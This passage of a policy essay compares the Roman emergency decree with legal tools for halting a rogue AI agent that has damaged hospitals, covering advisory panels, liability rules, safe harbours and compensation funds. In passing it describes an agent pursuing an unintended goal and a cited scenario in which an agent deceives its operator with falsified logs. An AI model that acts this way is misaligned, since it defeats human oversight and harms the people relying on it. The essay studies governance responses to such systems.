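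A reluctant developer would respond faster to a statutory order. Defying one under the AI Kill Switch Act could cost up to $20 million a day, twice the total cost of the three-day halt in this case. But the Secretary of Homeland Security would first have to determine that a covered incident had occurred. Damage of $30 million is below the bill's $100 million threshold, so the Secretary would need another ground, such as finding that the agent was pursuing a goal nobody intended. An official who was 60% confident might hesitate to sign that finding, so an expert panel would still be useful under the Act.

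An indemnity would pay the hospitals nothing, because it covers only what the person who acted owes, and under its contracts the developer owes them nothing. It would help the cloud host more, since the host might owe the developer damages. But if an official promised an indemnity on a Friday night without a statute behind it, the promise would be about as reliable as the Senate's vote of immunity for Cicero. Federal law generally forbids agencies to make open-ended promises of money that Congress has not appropriated, as the Supreme Court noted in the Agent Orange case.

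### The case for advice

A panel can advise quickly because it needs no legal power to do so. Colgan and colleagues give four reasons why the people running a rogue system might fail to stop it. One is that nobody can agree soon enough that the operators have lost control. A respected panel could settle that disagreement. It could also address the developer, the host and foreign companies at the same time, including some that no national regulator could give orders to.

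Volunteers managed something similar against Conficker, a computer worm that began spreading in November 2008. Antivirus firms, internet providers and the companies that register domain names worked together to block the addresses from which the worm took instructions. One participant, whom Perez quotes, said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". The group still largely kept the worm's makers from using the computers they had infected, although millions stayed infected.

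A panel that can only advise also has no power that a later government could extend to other uses, as Israel's governments did when they applied their emergency regulations to labour disputes. Even if the panel called a strike an emergency, nobody would have to follow its advice.

Finally, whoever acts on advice must justify the act afterwards and cannot cite an order as a defence. This argument, the closest to Gross's, works well for the cloud host, which a customer may sue. It hardly works for the regulator, who has immunity, or for a developer whose contract already allows the halt.

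### The case against it

If a panel urges everyone to act, the company most willing to act decides for all of them, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. Suppose the alarm is false and five companies could each interrupt the hospitals' service. If each independently has a one in five chance of acting, the chance that at least one cuts the hospitals off is 67%.

Now suppose the alarm is real and ending the attack takes four companies, each of which is independently 80% likely to act. The chance that all four act is 41%. The same advice can interrupt the hospitals over a false alarm and fail to stop a real attack. A declaration would work better if it named the companies and specified what each should do. The Senate's formula never included such specific instructions.

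Cautious companies may wait for an order however clear the advice is, and their lawyers could point to McDonnell Douglas. In Eastern Air Lines' lawsuit over its late jets, the trial judge accepted only written government orders as an excuse and did not let the jury hear evidence of informal pressure, according to the Fifth Circuit's *Eastern Air Lines, Inc. v. McDonnell Douglas Corporation* (1976). The jury then found that none of the 7,426 days of delay was excusable. On appeal, McDonnell Douglas won only a new trial, six years after Eastern had sued. A general counsel who knows this history will ask the panel for written advice, and probably for an order as well.

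Advice is also hard to tell from a threat if the government giving it can hurt the company in other ways. The advocacy group ARI (2026) wrote in August that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". Publishing the declaration and its evidence would help outsiders judge the advice, but it would not reveal what an official later told the company in private.

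Repeated use could also lead companies to obey every declaration out of habit, and the panel could then in effect give orders without the court review that a statute would provide. Companies might instead come to ignore the declarations, leaving the panel with no other way to influence them. The World Health Organization has some experience of this second problem, since it can declare an international health emergency but its recommendations are not binding. In January 2020 its expert committee at first could not agree on whether Covid-19 qualified. A week later the organisation declared an emergency and recommended no travel restrictions, but many governments imposed them anyway. The delay also shows that an advisory body can be slow to act, although a panel of five engineers could probably decide faster than a committee advising almost every country in the world.

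Naming the companies and publishing the evidence would answer some of these objections, but no wording of the decree can make a timid company act. I expect advice to work best where several willing companies need to coordinate, and worst where one unwilling company controls the system.

### How well the Roman comparison fits

A consul who found men willing to follow him could lead them up the Aventine. The regulator in the example has no one to lead and cannot shut the system down itself. The consul's role therefore falls to the developer or the cloud host, which nobody elected and whose managers answer to shareholders.

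A consul also acted in person, so Decius knew whom to prosecute. Inside a company, an engineer might halt an agent on a manager's instructions after a lawyer has approved the shutdown. Soon there may be no person making the decision during an incident. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", using an AI system to watch its other agents. Responsibility would then lie with the people who had chosen the trigger months earlier, and an emergency declaration at the time of the incident would come too late to influence them.

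The consul's practical protection from trial ended when he left office, within a year. A modern regulator's immunity covers what she did in office, so it continues after she leaves. A company has no such period of protection, and a customer can sue it as soon as it acts, but it can also afford to defend the case for years.

Unlike a consul facing exile, a developer can insure itself against many claims, raise its prices, or use its contracts to make customers bear the loss. A model state bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would void contracts that force others to cover a frontier developer's liability, and would bar liability waivers. Such a law would bring a developer's exposure somewhat closer to a consul's, but the developer would still risk only money.

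A false alarm would usually do much less harm than one under the Roman decree, because most of the hospitals could start using the agent again on Monday, while Opimius could not bring his prisoners back to life. It is therefore reasonable to encourage a halt on weaker evidence than a consul should ever have accepted. The exception is a hospital that can no longer treat its patients safely without the agent, because a mistaken halt there could kill people.

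A new panel would also lack the hold over a chief executive that the Senate had over a consul. The leading senators had mostly been consuls themselves, and a consul who ignored them would have to sit among them for the rest of his life. The panel might have better scientific judgment than the Senate, but it would depend just as much on others for its evidence. The senators learned about Catiline largely from Cicero, who wanted them to act, whereas the panel would learn about the agent largely from its developer, which might not want the panel to act. Colgan and colleagues describe a scenario in which the agent deceives even its operator with falsified logs.

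### Giving advice legal consequences

Legislators could keep the panel's findings non-binding and still attach consequences to them. The European Union has part of such a system. According to Perez, the AI Act lets a scientific panel issue a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the Union. The alert may lead the EU's AI Office to evaluate the model, but the panel cannot demand access to the model or make anyone act on its findings. For the hospitals, an alert would add an official warning and perhaps an investigation, but it would not settle who pays.

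Perez wants to make evidence from customers harder to ignore. A hospital that discovers a serious incident with a high-risk system must currently tell the provider before it tells the authorities. He proposes that the hospital tell both at once, and that the authority must give a reasoned decision within a fixed time. An advisory decree would not otherwise oblige the authority to respond.

Connecticut has linked expert findings to liability more directly. From 2027 to 2030 the state can approve up to five independent organisations to check whether AI models meet safety standards. Their findings can serve as evidence in certain private lawsuits over injury or property damage, but not in the state's own enforcement cases. The scheme doesn't cover emergency declarations, but a similar rule for them would help a cloud host that acted on a declaration and hurt a developer that ignored one in such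 lawsuits.

A safe harbour, a rule that protects people who meet certain conditions, could make cautious people more willing to act. The proposals so far mostly protect good conduct in general rather than good-faith halts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes reduced penalties or immunity for firms that find a violation through systematic audits, disclose it promptly and correct it, with exceptions for serious or bad-faith cases. In the example, this would reward the developer for admitting what its agent had done. Gross's model depends on officials being similarly candid but gives them little reason to be.

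An Illinois bill that OpenAI supports would limit developers' liability for disasters causing, for example, 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), the main conditions are that the developer did not act intentionally or recklessly and that it published its safety reports. A legislature could add that continuing after a panel's declaration without a good reason counts as reckless. However, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on one developer's policy blueprint, argued that liability "with no blanket safe harbor" is what would give the developer's other duties consequences.

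The closest existing legal protection for companies that jointly halt AI systems is section 708 of the Defense Production Act. It lets the president invite companies to agree on a plan to meet a threat to national defence. The official in charge must certify that the plan is necessary, and the Attorney General must find that nothing less harmful to competition would work. Companies that follow the plan then have a defence against antitrust claims. They also have a defence against breach of contract claims if the breach was mainly caused by carrying out the plan in an emergency, though they must still limit the other side's losses.

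The developer, the cloud host and the other companies involved could use such a plan to agree who would stop what after a declaration. That would deal with much of the coordination problem and reassure the host's lawyers. It would also weaken any contract claim the hospitals had. The companies would have to prepare the plan well in advance, because the government must give at least seven days' public notice before they meet.

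Companies could get some of this protection without the government. On appeal, McDonnell Douglas benefited from a clause in its contracts that excused delays caused by government acts. According to LexPlug's summary of the ruling, *Eastern Air Lines, Inc. v. McDonnell Douglas Corp*, the clause covered informal pressure if it was coercive. A panel's advice might not be coercive enough, so a cloud contract should name the panel's declaration as a ground for suspension.

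Strict liability works in the opposite way to a safe harbour. Under the Future of Life Institute bill, a frontier developer would be liable for catastrophic harm even if it had been careful. If a rule like that covered the $30 million of damage here, the developer would expect to pay $18 million for letting the agent keep running, whether or not a panel had warned it. The declaration would then matter less as a warning and more as information about the danger. But strict liability for the attack would not compensate hospitals that lost money because the developer halted the agent.

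A compensation fund could pay those harmed by an AI halt. Under the PREP Act of 2005, the US health secretary can already issue an emergency declaration that protects makers of vaccines and other medical products from most lawsuits, while people seriously injured by those products can apply to a federal programme for compensation. That programme has compensated only a tiny share of those who applied over Covid-19 products, so a fund for AI halts would need simple rules and money set aside beforehand, perhaps from a levy on developers.

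Such a fund should probably not pay the whole loss. Perez proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities have a duty to maintain a minimum level of service, such as triage in hospitals, when an AI system stops. If the fund paid 80% of the $9 million, the hospitals would still lose $1.8 million between them, which would give them a reason to keep paper charts and a spare rota ready.
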